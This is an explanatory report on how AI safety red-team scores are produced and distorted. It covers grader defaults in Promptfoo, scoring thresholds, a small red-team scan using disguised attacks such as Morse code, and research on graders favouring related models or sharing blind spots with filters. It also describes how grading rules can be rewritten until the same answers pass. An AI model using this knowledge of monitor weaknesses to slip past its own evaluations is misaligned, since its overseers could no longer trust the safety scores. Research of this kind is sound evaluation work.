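In November 2026, Promptfoo's default OpenAI grader for red-team runs was still GPT-5, while its default for ordinary tests, such as whether an insurer's assistant quotes the right deductible, was the newer GPT-6 Sol. An insurer that accepts these defaults might therefore check its assistant's accuracy with one model and its safety with an older one. According to Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*, the default for ordinary tests also depends on which provider's login details the software finds, so a developer with only an Anthropic account may get an Anthropic grader.

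Replacing Promptfoo's red-team grader is easier to get wrong than the short instructions suggest, because the documentation is inconsistent about the `redteam.provider` setting. According to the configuration page, it controls both writing attacks and grading, but according to *Configuring Inference*, it controls only grading. An insurer that wants to keep Promptfoo's attacks but grade the answers with its own model would need to check which is true in its version.

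A worse problem affects users who name the model under test in a field called `defaultTest.provider`. In red-team runs, Promptfoo checks that field for a grader before it checks the field intended for one. An insurer could enter Claude as the grader, see no error message, and not realise that the assistant's model was grading its own answers. Promptfoo documents the problem and a fix, which is to name the tested model elsewhere in the file. But someone who didn't know about the problem could tell a supervisor in good faith that an outside model had done the grading.

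Changing the grader's instructions can affect the score as much as changing the grader. Promptfoo lets users write their own guidance for each type of attack, and the grader follows it when it conflicts with the standard criteria. In Promptfoo's example, a financial company explains that its assistant has to discuss funds by name, so the grader should fail only answers that recommend buying or selling. Without that instruction, the grader might also fail answers that only discuss a fund.

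An insurer could use the same feature to define what counts as promising a payout. It might instruct the grader to pass "that should be fine" and fail only an explicit commitment to pay, perhaps because its lawyers have concluded that casual reassurance doesn't bind the company. But a product team that had just seen a bad result a week before launch could write the same instruction, and the score would improve without any change to the assistant.

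The paid version makes such experiments quick. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* for July 2025 explain that users can change the grading rules and apply them to answers already collected, without running the attacks again. If a rule is wrong, correcting it and regrading everything is fairer than overturning a few awkward verdicts by hand. But regrading also lets a team keep rewriting the rules until the same answers pass.

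Such changes leave some traces. Promptfoo can display the full instructions that the grader received and filter for results that a person has rated by hand. A reviewer with access to the project could compare the guidance with the standard criteria and ask when the team wrote it, but a supervisor who receives only a percentage can't do either.

### From individual verdicts to a single figure

A threshold turns a graded answer into a pass or a failure. With Foundry's default of 3, violence in a story passes if it isn't graphic or glorified, while a threat of violence should fail. Suppose the grader scores 200 answers for violence and rates 150 very low (0–1), 30 low (2–3), 16 medium (4–5) and 4 high (6–7). At the default threshold, 20 answers fail, so the defect rate (Microsoft's term for the share of answers above the threshold) is 10 per cent. The rate drops to 2 per cent if the customer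 raises the threshold to 5, and rises to 25 per cent if the customer lowers it to 1.

Microsoft encourages customers to adjust the threshold to their field, which is reasonable because an insurer's claims assistant has to discuss assaults and injuries that would be out of place in a children's game. But anyone who reads the "2 per cent" figure needs to know that the insurer chose a threshold that lets threats pass.

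Promptfoo scores answers from 0 for a complete failure to 1 for a clean pass. In its ordinary tests, the grader can return both a pass-or-fail verdict and a score. Unless the user sets a threshold, the verdict decides the result, so an answer can pass with a score of 0. If the grader returns only a score, any score above 0 passes, even 0.1. Anyone who adds their own checks to a safety test therefore needs to set a threshold.

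Promptfoo also gives each red-team run a risk score from 0 to 10, based on severity, probability and impact. Each type of attack has a default severity, which the user can override. An insurer that downgraded unauthorized promises from "high" to "low" would presumably get a lower risk score even though every answer and verdict stayed the same.

### A scan of three models in August 2025

A small published test shows how several of these choices combine. In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Fox (2025), a developer at Microsoft, used the company's red teaming agent on a shopping assistant for a fictional outdoor-equipment store. The assistant used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that it looked up relevant records and gave them to the model along with the question. Fox ran it on three small models. The attack success rate was 0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o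 mini (hosted by Microsoft), 2 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 12.5 per cent for Hermes 3, which Fox chose because it was described as "neutrally-aligned". All three models are now old, and the figures are useful only as an illustration.

Fox gives the number of attacks only for Hermes, which failed 7 of 56. The calculations here assume that the other two models also faced 56 attacks each. The reported 2 per cent fits that assumption, since one successful attack in 56 is 1.8 per cent.

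A result of 0 out of 56 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent. If each attack has a 5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 56 fail is 0.95⁵⁶, or about 6 per cent. If the true rate is 2 per cent, all 56 fail about a third of the time. The scan therefore can't distinguish between the first two models, and their order could easily reverse if someone ran it again.

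The chance of a perfect score depends heavily on the number of attacks:

| True attack success rate | Chance of a 0% score with 5 attacks | With 56 attacks | With 300 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 57% | 5% |
| 2% | 90% | 32% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 77% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

By default, Promptfoo writes five original attacks for each plugin, then reworks them. Someone who saw no failures in those five alone would learn very little about that risk. The reworked versions add to the total, but they aren't independent, because a model that refuses a question in plain English may well refuse it in code for the same reason. Fox's scan also sent several versions of the same questions, so 56 attacks probably contain less information than assumed in the table.

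The gap between 0 and 12.5 per cent is harder to put down to luck. If the Microsoft-hosted model and Hermes were equally vulnerable and seven attacks succeeded in total, all seven would fall on Hermes only about 6 times in 1,000. But the scan didn't compare the two models on equal terms. Azure's content filter caught many of the attacks on the hosted model, so the 0 per cent is a score for the model and filter together. Hermes ran through Ollama, software for running open models, and Fox mentions adding Microsoft's filter to it only as a next step. Fox expected the hosted model to score 0 per cent without the filter too, but didn't report testing this.

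A Microsoft employee used Microsoft's attacks and grader, and the model Microsoft hosted did best. The filter and differences in the models' safety training could explain that result without any bias in the grader. But a filter and a grader from the same company might miss the same harmful answers, and a scan like this one wouldn't reveal that.

The choice of attacks affected the result even within the Hermes run. Simple disguises, such as putting the question into Morse code, worked 2 times out of 24, or 8 per cent. A combination of two techniques that had done well in earlier scans worked 3 times out of 16, or 19 per cent. If Fox had used only the simple disguises, the overall figure would have been a third lower, and with only the combination it would have been 50 per cent higher. With so few attacks, some of that difference may be chance.

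One of the seven successful attacks was debatable. Asked for help with something dangerous, the assistant recommended an unrelated product from the shop's catalogue and added that it wasn't suitable for that purpose. Fox concedes that the answer didn't exactly explain how to do what the attacker wanted, but the grader decided that the assistant had tried hard enough to help and counted the answer as a failure. If a reviewer disagreed, the rate would fall from 12.5 to 10.7 per cent. In a run of 56, each verdict changes the rate by 1.8 points, which is the whole difference between the first two models.

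Fox recommends a much more comprehensive scan before a new model and prompt go into use. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of successful attacks is below 1 per cent, a tester would need about 300 independent attacks with no successes. Running that many attacks costs money. Microsoft (2025) bills customers of the red teaming agent by how much they use its evaluators, and Promptfoo limits the number of attacks in its open-source version, even for users who supply their own models.

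## When the grader is related to the model it grades

In Fox's scan, Microsoft's filter and Microsoft's grader could have missed the same harmful answers. A grader may also be more lenient with text from its own maker's models. Neither effect requires a bad motive, so honest, careful staff could still get a score that overstates the model's safety. An insurer that builds its claims assistant on an OpenAI model and accepts Promptfoo's default grader runs both risks.

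### How leniency and shared blind spots change a score

Self-preference is a grader model's tendency to rate its own or closely related models' outputs more favourably than their quality warrants. In a safety test, the clearest measure of it is the difference between the grader's false-pass rates for a related model and an unrelated one. The false-pass rate is the percentage of a model's outputs that the grader passes among those people have labelled unsafe. If the grader passes 20 per cent of the related model's unsafe outputs and 10 per cent of the unrelated model's, the difference is 10 percentage points. A grader that is equally lenient with every model may miss many failures, but it has no self-preference.

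A difference of that size can change which model looks safer. Suppose the insurer tests two versions of its assistant, one running on an OpenAI model and the other on a rival's, with 1,000 attacks each. An OpenAI model grades both and never marks a safe answer as unsafe.

| | Related model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are truly unsafe | 100 (10%) | 90 (9%) |
| Unsafe answers that the grader passes | 20 (20% of 100) | 9 (10% of 90) |
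| Unsafe answers that the grader reports | 80 (8.0%) | 81 (8.1%) |

The related model is less safe but gets the better score. This happens easily here because the two models' true rates are so close that the grader only has to miss more than 19 per cent of the related model's failures. If the related model were unsafe in 18 per cent of cases, twice the rival's rate, the grader would have to miss more than 55 per cent of that model's failures to give it the better score.

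Correlated errors are mistakes that two systems make on the same cases more often than they would by chance. They do the most damage when one system is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful responses and the insurer's filter lets 100 of them through, a failure rate of 10 per cent. A grader whose mistakes are independent of the filter's might miss 10 of those 100 and report a rate of 9 per cent. A grader whose mistakes are strongly correlated with the filter's might miss 60 and report 4 per cent.

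These two graders could look equally good when tested alone. If the independent grader also misses 90 of the 900 responses that the filter stopped, and the similar one misses 40, each misses 100 of the 1,000 in total. Both would be advertised with a 10 per cent miss rate, and only a test on the responses that got past the filter would distinguish them.

Self-preference and shared mistakes overlap. If a grader and a related model learned the same mistake in training, the grader will pass that model's wrong answers, and this will look like self-preference in a comparison of false-pass rates. Models from different companies can also share mistakes, in which case the grader passes everyone's errors and the comparison shows no difference.

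### The first experiments, on news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections. They then showed each model pairs of unlabelled summaries, one of them its own, and asked it to pick the better one. In a separate task, they asked it to pick the one it had written. They ran every pair in both orders because the order alone often changed the answer. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25 per cent of cases and Llama 2 in 89 per cent.

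All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over summaries written by people. Some of this preference must have been unwarranted, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 can't both be right if each prefers its own summaries to the other's. But the experiment had no human ratings to show how much of each model's preference was justified.

GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time, so Panickssery's team asked whether recognition caused the preference. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, and the better the models recognised it, the more they preferred it. The team also labelled each summary with the wrong author. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their name, but on the other the labels made no clear difference.

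*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) later reported a similar link in cases where the grader's own answer was wrong, when preferring it does more harm. The correlation between a grader recognising its own answer and preferring it was 0.63.

### Whether the grader's own answers are simply better

A good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often the best ones. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to separate merit from bias by having 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. They used maths, factual and coding questions with answers that a program could check.

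The models that did best at the tasks favoured their own answers most, and they were usually right to. When only one of two maths answers was correct and the largest Qwen model chose its own, it was right 97 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86 per cent of cases. Graders made this mistake less often when they reasoned at length before deciding.

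Even the 86 per cent may not be favouritism, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra support the grader gave its own wrong answer as self-preference.

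With this control, about half of the results from four earlier experiments lost statistical significance. Llama 3.1 8B had given its own wrong answers on a reading test an average probability of 33.5 per cent. After the correction the figure was −7.6, meaning it gave other models' wrong answers slightly more support than its own. In a test of general helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B's figure fell from 43.5 to 22.9 per cent, still a substantial bias. Among the Qwen models in that test, the bias disappeared in those with 3 billion parameters or fewer, but 5 points remained at 7 billion and 12 at 32 billion. This pattern is a reason not to dismiss the effect in today's much larger models, though it comes from one model family and one test.

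In most of these experiments, the grader chose between two answers, whereas a red-team grader usually sees one answer and passes or fails it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested a setup much closer to red-team grading. They gave 12 models one answer and one criterion at a time, and looked only at criteria that the answer had failed. They then divided each grader's false-pass rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 2 would mean the grader was twice as likely to wrongly pass its own answers.

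On coding problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model, which isn't clearly different from 1. GPT-5 was the most accurate grader, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct, so its ratio of 20 probably compares two small rates. On simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 models had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant.

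Pombal's team also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that need judgment. No program could check these, so the team used a majority vote of five graders as the reference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.5 and scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. The Llama models had ratios well below 1, and the two Claude models also showed no self-preference. Self-preference was stronger for criteria on communication and emergency referrals than for those on accuracy.

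GPT-5 is Promptfoo's default red-team grader. Deciding whether an assistant should have referred a report of a sagging ceiling to a person is much more like judging an emergency referral than counting commas. However, the experiment measured the quality of answers to ordinary requests, and the ratio could be quite different for answers to an attack.

Newer experiments on answer quality have produced conflicting evidence on whether the effect is general. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reported that every grader it tested on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which used pairs of equally good answers, found that 8 of 20 graders favoured their own answers, 9 were biased against their own and 3 were close to neutral.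 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers.

Two other papers found no effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data on models choosing between texts and detected no preference for their own. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), graders decided whether AI reviewers had found errors planted in scientific papers, and they didn't noticeably favour reviewers from their own company. That question leaves less room for taste than most, since a review either mentions the planted error or doesn't. Self-preference seems to depend heavily on the model and task, so finding none in one grader is weak evidence about its next version.

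### Relatives and models trained on the grader's answers

An insurer will more often grade a model's output with a larger, smaller, older or newer model from the same family, and will seldom use the same model. A family is a line of models that one developer has built on a common design.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much graders from four model families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, favored answers from their own family, without letting any model grade its own text. The Qwen grader supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while the Yi grader showed almost no preference for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the best in the group and Yi's were the worst, which shows how easily quality can distort such a measurement.

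The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the grader. They measured how much more support each family's answers got from that family's grader than from the other three. Qwen and Yi both had a preference of 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Adding human verdicts on 248 pairs of answers barely changed the estimate, although the people often disagreed with each other. *Play Favorites* (2025) accounts for quality in a similar way. It uses human scores to predict a grader's scores, and counts as bias only the extra credit the grader gives to its own or its family's answers.

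Familiarity may explain part of the effect. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, graders assigned word fragments in related models' answers about twice the probability, on average, that they assigned to those in unrelated models' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. The analysis is correlational, but it is consistent with the idea that a grader can favour text that resembles its own without identifying which model wrote it.

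Such resemblance can also pass between companies. Developers often train a model on answers from another company's model, which is cheaper than paying people to write them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) coined that term for the inflated scores that such a "student" model gets when the grader is related to the model that wrote its training data.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two small models, from Mistral and Qwen, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between these students. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related grader, the model whose answers it was trained on, exceeds the average of its win rates under both graders. If GPT-4o gave its student 60 per cent of the wins and Gemini gave the same student 40 per cent,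 the average would be 50 per cent and the score 20 per cent. They then averaged the two students' scores in each contest.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the relationship between the grader and the source of the training data became more distant:

| Relation between the grader and the model that wrote the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
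| The writer had itself learned from the grader's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between the GPT-4o and Llama students, at −0.1 per cent for the Mistral versions and 1.7 per cent for the Qwen versions. So training on a grader's answers doesn't always produce leakage.

The graders did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, so recognition can't explain these results as it might explain the earlier ones. The answers still carried traces of their source, because a small program trained to tell the three types of student apart was right 82 per cent of the time. In a later check, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

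An insurer might train a small open model from Mistral on GPT's answers to old claims and then grade it with GPT. For grading purposes, the model would be partly an OpenAI model, and so related to its grader. If the insurer buys a model instead, it may not be able to find out how closely that model is related to the grader, because developers often don't disclose their training data.

### Evidence from safety grading

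All the experiments so far measured how good or correct an answer was. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI evaluation, extends this concern to safety, saying that a conflict of interest arises when a model grades safety-filtered versions of itself or a closely related model. Strictly speaking, the survey describes self-preference, since any conflict of interest belongs to the model's owner.

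Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted half of the user's last message in each of 50 medical conversations. A safe reply would acknowledge that something was missing or ask about it, instead of giving confident advice. Four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, replied to each conversation, and the same four models graded all 200 replies.

After adjusting for how lenient each grader was in general, Afrasyab found that graders were more lenient with their own company's model. GPT-5.5 gained about 10 percentage points from this, enough to change which model looked safest. But the statistical support is thin. Afrasyab compared the real pairing of graders and models with all 24 possible pairings and got a p-value of 0.04, or 1 in 24, the lowest this test can give with four models. Afrasyab added the analysis only after reviewers commented on the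 work.

Leniency towards every model was at least as large a problem. On a sample of 50 replies, the graders approved between 66 and 84 per cent, while two independent clinicians approved 52 and 70 per cent. The size of the gap therefore depends on which clinician the graders are compared with.

*aipsy-judge* (2026), on the psychological safety of chatbots, shows how general leniency can look like self-preference. Gemini gave its own replies an average of 4.14, with higher scores meaning safer replies, about one point more than the 3.16 they got from GPT-5 and Claude. But Gemini was the most lenient grader overall, with an average of 4.56 against 4.05 for GPT-5 and 3.67 for Claude. Subtracting this general difference of about 0.7 leaves only about 0.3 points that are specific to Gemini's own replies.

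A grader's bias matters more when the tested models have similar scores. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of Claude, Gemini and GPT models to grade how seven models handle risks to children. Failure rates ranged from 2 to 58 per cent, so a small bias in the graders would be unlikely to move a model from one end of the ranking to the other. It could matter much more to an insurer choosing between two models with low failure rates.

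Two other safety evaluations looked for an effect and didn't find one. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents act in risky situations, used a panel of three graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For four of the tested models, it replaced the grader from the same company with one from DeepSeek and regraded 250 samples. The share of samples judged safe changed by at most 2.0 points, and all four confidence intervals included zero. However, the other two graders stayed the same, so the panel could have hidden a bias that a single grader would show.

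*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, compared verdicts by a GPT grader and a Gemini grader. The graders agreed on 60 per cent of replies by GPT-3.5 and 62 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5, and the researchers took the similar rates as evidence that neither grader favoured its own model family. This is weak evidence, because agreement rates don't show which grader was more lenient. If each grader were more lenient towards its own family, they would disagree about replies from both models, and the agreement rates could still be similar.

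### Mistakes that models from different companies share

Correlated errors are better documented than self-preference, although most of the evidence concerns factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time.

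Models from the same developer were more likely to agree on errors, by 2 percentage points in that collection and nearly 7 in a larger one. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even if different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as graders, counting an answer as correct if it matched the grader's own. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, because the grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

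To compare models of different ability, one has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they match on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually match on 91 per cent, they have covered half of the possible distance between chance and perfect agreement:

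(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was. They then had nine graders, working without an answer key, mark the answers of 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' true accuracy.

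In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41 per cent, against 51 per cent for the Llama model). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so using better graders may not solve the problem.

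Choosing a grader from another family reduces the overlap in errors, but probably by less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models labelled products for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 for two graders from the same family and 0.34 for graders from different families. By the paper's formula, *n* graders with an average error correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent graders, so two from the same family would be equivalent to 1.3 and two from different families to 1.5.

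Larger groups lose much more independent evidence to shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders provided as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were unrelated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or the wording of the instructions didn't eliminate the shared errors. An insurer that uses a panel of graders would therefore have much less evidence than the number of votes suggests.

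*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) comes closest to the case of a grader checking a filter. It compared a safety grader called Jev with two models built to filter harmful text, using 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently passed 11.2 per cent of them, and it never confidently failed a harmless response. When the filters were set to refer as many cases for a second opinion as Jev did, Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 10.9 per cent of the harmful responses and WildGuard 12.4 per cent.

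Similar miss rates don't show that the models missed the same responses, though the paper calls this a shared blind spot. If Jev's errors were unrelated to Llama Guard's, both would miss only about 3 of the 267. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, both would miss the same 29. In the second case, Jev would report almost no failures from an application that used Llama Guard as its filter, however many harmful responses got through.

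### How many unsafe answers a fair comparison needs

An insurer could measure self-preference in its own test by comparing false-pass rates of 20 and 10 per cent, as in the example at the start, but it would need a fairly large sample. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The standard approximation for the number of unsafe outputs in each group is then:

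*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With *p*₁ = 0.20 and *p*₂ = 0.10, the required sample is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 unsafe outputs each from the related and unrelated models. With 50 from each, the insurer would have only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting the difference. To detect a gap between 20 and 15 per cent, it would need about 900 from each.

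People have to confirm that these outputs are unsafe, and they can't check only the ones the grader failed, because that would miss the false passes. If the related model answers 10 per cent of attacks unsafely, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 of its answers to find 200 unsafe ones, and about 2,200 from a rival with a 9 per cent rate. Stronger attacks would raise the share of unsafe answers, but the grader might handle those answers differently from ordinary unsafe ones.

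Even 200 may be too few, because reworked versions of one attack aren't independent and human labels are uncertain. In Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' study, a second parent reviewed 30 cases that another parent had already judged, and the two agreed 78 per cent of the time. Random labelling errors would usually make a real difference between the groups look smaller.

The insurer would also have to check whether the related model's failures are just harder to spot than the rival's. It can run the same 400 unsafe outputs through an unrelated grader, which takes no further human work. If that grader also passes 20 per cent of the related model's outputs and 10 per cent of the rival's, the outputs themselves probably explain the gap.

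### What separating staff can't fix

If OpenAI moved Promptfoo's staff into a separate company, with no pay tied to model sales, they would have less reason to write lenient grading instructions or choose easy attacks. But if they kept the same OpenAI model as the grader, with the same instructions, it would produce the same verdicts on the same transcripts. Any self-preference in that model, and any blind spots it shares with OpenAI's other models, would remain because they come from its training rather than the staff's incentives.

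Using a grader from another company might reduce both self-preference and correlated errors. It should remove most self-preference, since the grader wouldn't be grading its own answers or a related model's, unless one model had learned from the other's outputs. It would remove only part of the correlated errors, because models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

The insurer could also end up with a worse grader. In *aipsy-judge*, GPT-5 flagged failures to keep proper boundaries with users in 29 per cent of the relevant replies, and Gemini in 5 per cent. An insurer that replaced GPT-5 with Gemini to avoid self-preference would have lost most of those warnings, whichever company's model it was testing. Before switching, it should compare both graders with human labels on its own transcripts. Reading only the answers the graders disagree on would take less work, but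 it would miss every failure that both of them pass.

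## What independence means in auditing, and whether it applies

An insurer that chooses a better grader gets a more accurate score, but the supervisor who receives the score still has to decide how much to rely on it. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories work under detailed independence rules. These rules show which arrangements lawmakers forbid and which they allow with safeguards, though they weren't written for chatbots.

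### Who is assessing whom

In a first-party assessment, the supplier checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the customer checks it, and in a third-party assessment, a body independent of both does. For example, if a toymaker tests its paint for lead, the test is first-party. A test of the same paint by a department store before it stocks the toy is second-party, and a test by an outside laboratory is third-party.

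The claims assistant is harder to classify because OpenAI supplies the model to the insurer, and the insurer supplies the assistant to policyholders. An insurer that runs Promptfoo is therefore both a customer checking the model it bought and a supplier checking its own product. To a policyholder or supervisor, the result is a first-party assessment. Using a tool from OpenAI, a separate company, doesn't make the test third-party, because OpenAI also supplied the assistant's model.

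Being a separate company isn't enough to make an auditor independent. The international code of ethics for accountants, which the professional body ACCA (2025) publishes for its members, divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, often called independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead "a reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that the auditor had lost integrity, objectivity or scepticism. This hypothetical third party needn't be an accountant but understands the work well enough to weigh the facts the auditor knows or ought to know.

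An assessor can be independent in fact without appearing independent. If nothing improper influenced the grader's verdicts on the claims assistant, the test was independent in fact, but an outsider would still know that OpenAI had a stake in the result. An outsider would almost certainly not accept a test in OpenAI Presence as independent, because OpenAI also builds the agent there. A Promptfoo run with an unrelated grader and open transcripts would look much more independent of OpenAI, though the insurer would still be testing its own product.

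### Five threats to an auditor's judgment

Under the code, accountants have to look for five kinds of threat. The code doesn't bind software companies, but all five can arise when a model provider sells safety tests.

| Threat | Meaning in the code | The insurer runs Promptfoo on an OpenAI-based assistant | OpenAI builds and grades the agent in Presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest improperly influences judgment | OpenAI earns more if the assistant launches | The same, and OpenAI also has a project to deliver |
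| Self-review | Someone doesn't properly evaluate earlier work, their own or a colleague's, on which they now rely | Applies to the model, but not to the insurer's prompt or permissions | Applies to nearly the whole agent |
| Advocacy | Someone promotes a client's position so far that they lose objectivity | Mostly absent | OpenAI's engineers might help the insurer defend the agent to a supervisor |
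| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes someone too sympathetic | Mostly absent, since OpenAI may not know the insurer is running a test | Engineers may work beside the insurer's staff for months |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively | Promptfoo's staff answer to a company that sells the model | The same, and the customer may press for a launch date |

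Self-review can miss errors even when nobody wants a particular result. Suppose the insurer's policy is to pass every report of structural damage to a person. OpenAI's engineers turn this into a rule that mentions collapsed ceilings but not sagging ones, and give it to both the agent and the grader. The agent then doesn't pass the caller with the sagging ceiling to a person, and the grader marks the decision correct. A grader that worked from the insurer's original policy might have caught the mistake.

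An accountant who finds a serious threat must remove the interest or relationship behind it, apply safeguards that reduce the threat to an acceptable level, or turn down the work, which the code recognises is sometimes the only option. OpenAI can't remove its interest in selling models without leaving the business, so it would have to rely on safeguards or stop giving verdicts on its own models.

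ACCA's edition also warns accountants about automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output even when human reasoning or other information casts doubt on it. People who receive a neat percentage from a testing tool are probably at least as prone to this bias.

### What auditors may not sell to their audit clients

For large companies, lawmakers have replaced some of this judgment with lists of forbidden services. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling eight kinds of service to a client while auditing it, and lets the audit oversight board add others. It covers companies that report to the US securities regulator. In 2014 the European Union adopted a longer list for auditors of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

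| Service | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and preparing accounts | Banned | Banned |
| Designing or installing financial information systems | Banned | Banned, along with designing controls or risk management for financial information |
| Valuation | Banned, including appraisals, fairness opinions and reports on contributions in kind | Banned, unless a member state allows it |
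| Actuarial services | Banned | Related valuations are banned, unless a member state allows them |
| Internal audit | Outsourcing to the auditor is banned | Banned |
| Management | Banned | Any part in management or decision-making is banned |
| Human resources | Banned | Banned for recruiting managers who influence the accounts, designing the organisation and controlling costs |
| Investment services | Brokerage, investment advice and investment banking are banned | Dealing in, promoting or underwriting the client's shares is banned, as is most work on its financing and investment strategy |
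| Legal services | Banned, along with expert services unrelated to the audit | Banned for general counsel, negotiation and advocacy in litigation |
| Tax | Allowed with advance approval | Banned, though member states may allow everything except payroll tax and customs work |
| Payroll | Not listed separately | Banned |
| Other services | Allowed with advance approval, unless the oversight board bans them | Allowed with approval and within a fee cap, unless a member state bans them |

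EU member states can allow the tax and valuation work only if its direct effect on the accounts is absent or immaterial and the auditor documents the effect. In the US, the oversight board can also grant exemptions from the bans case by case.

Approval comes from the client's audit committee, a group of board members who, in the US, can't take consulting fees from the company. The committee also hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so managers don't choose who reviews their accounts. To limit familiarity between auditors and clients, US law separately requires a lead audit partner to step down after five years in a row. It also bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.

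Once an auditor has sold permitted services to a client for three or more years in a row, the EU caps its fees for those services at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If the audit cost €0.9 million, €1 million and €1.1 million, the average is €1 million and the cap is €700,000. Services that the law requires don't count towards the cap. PANA, the Polish audit regulator, explains in *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (2026) that the cap binds auditors directly, without national legislation. PANA adds that it covers only permitted services, so auditors can't use it to sell small amounts of banned ones.

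An AI provider would exceed such a cap by a wide margin. If the insurer paid OpenAI €1 million a year for the model and €100,000 for testing, the cap would limit OpenAI's fees for everything except testing to €70,000. If the insurer used the free version of Promptfoo, the limit would be zero. The comparison is rough, because a model is a product and an audit firm's extra services are mostly advice. But it shows that the usual proportions are reversed, with the model as the main business and testing as the sideline.

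Under another EU rule, an audit firm that gets more than 15 per cent of its total fees from one client for three years running must discuss the threat to its independence with that client's audit committee. No insurer is likely to provide that share of OpenAI's revenue, since 15 per cent of about $20 billion a year would be $3 billion. The EU also forbids audit fees that depend on the result, and here OpenAI's position is worse. An assistant generates charges for using the model only if it passes its test and goes live, so OpenAI's income from the model works rather like a contingent fee even if the test has a fixed price.

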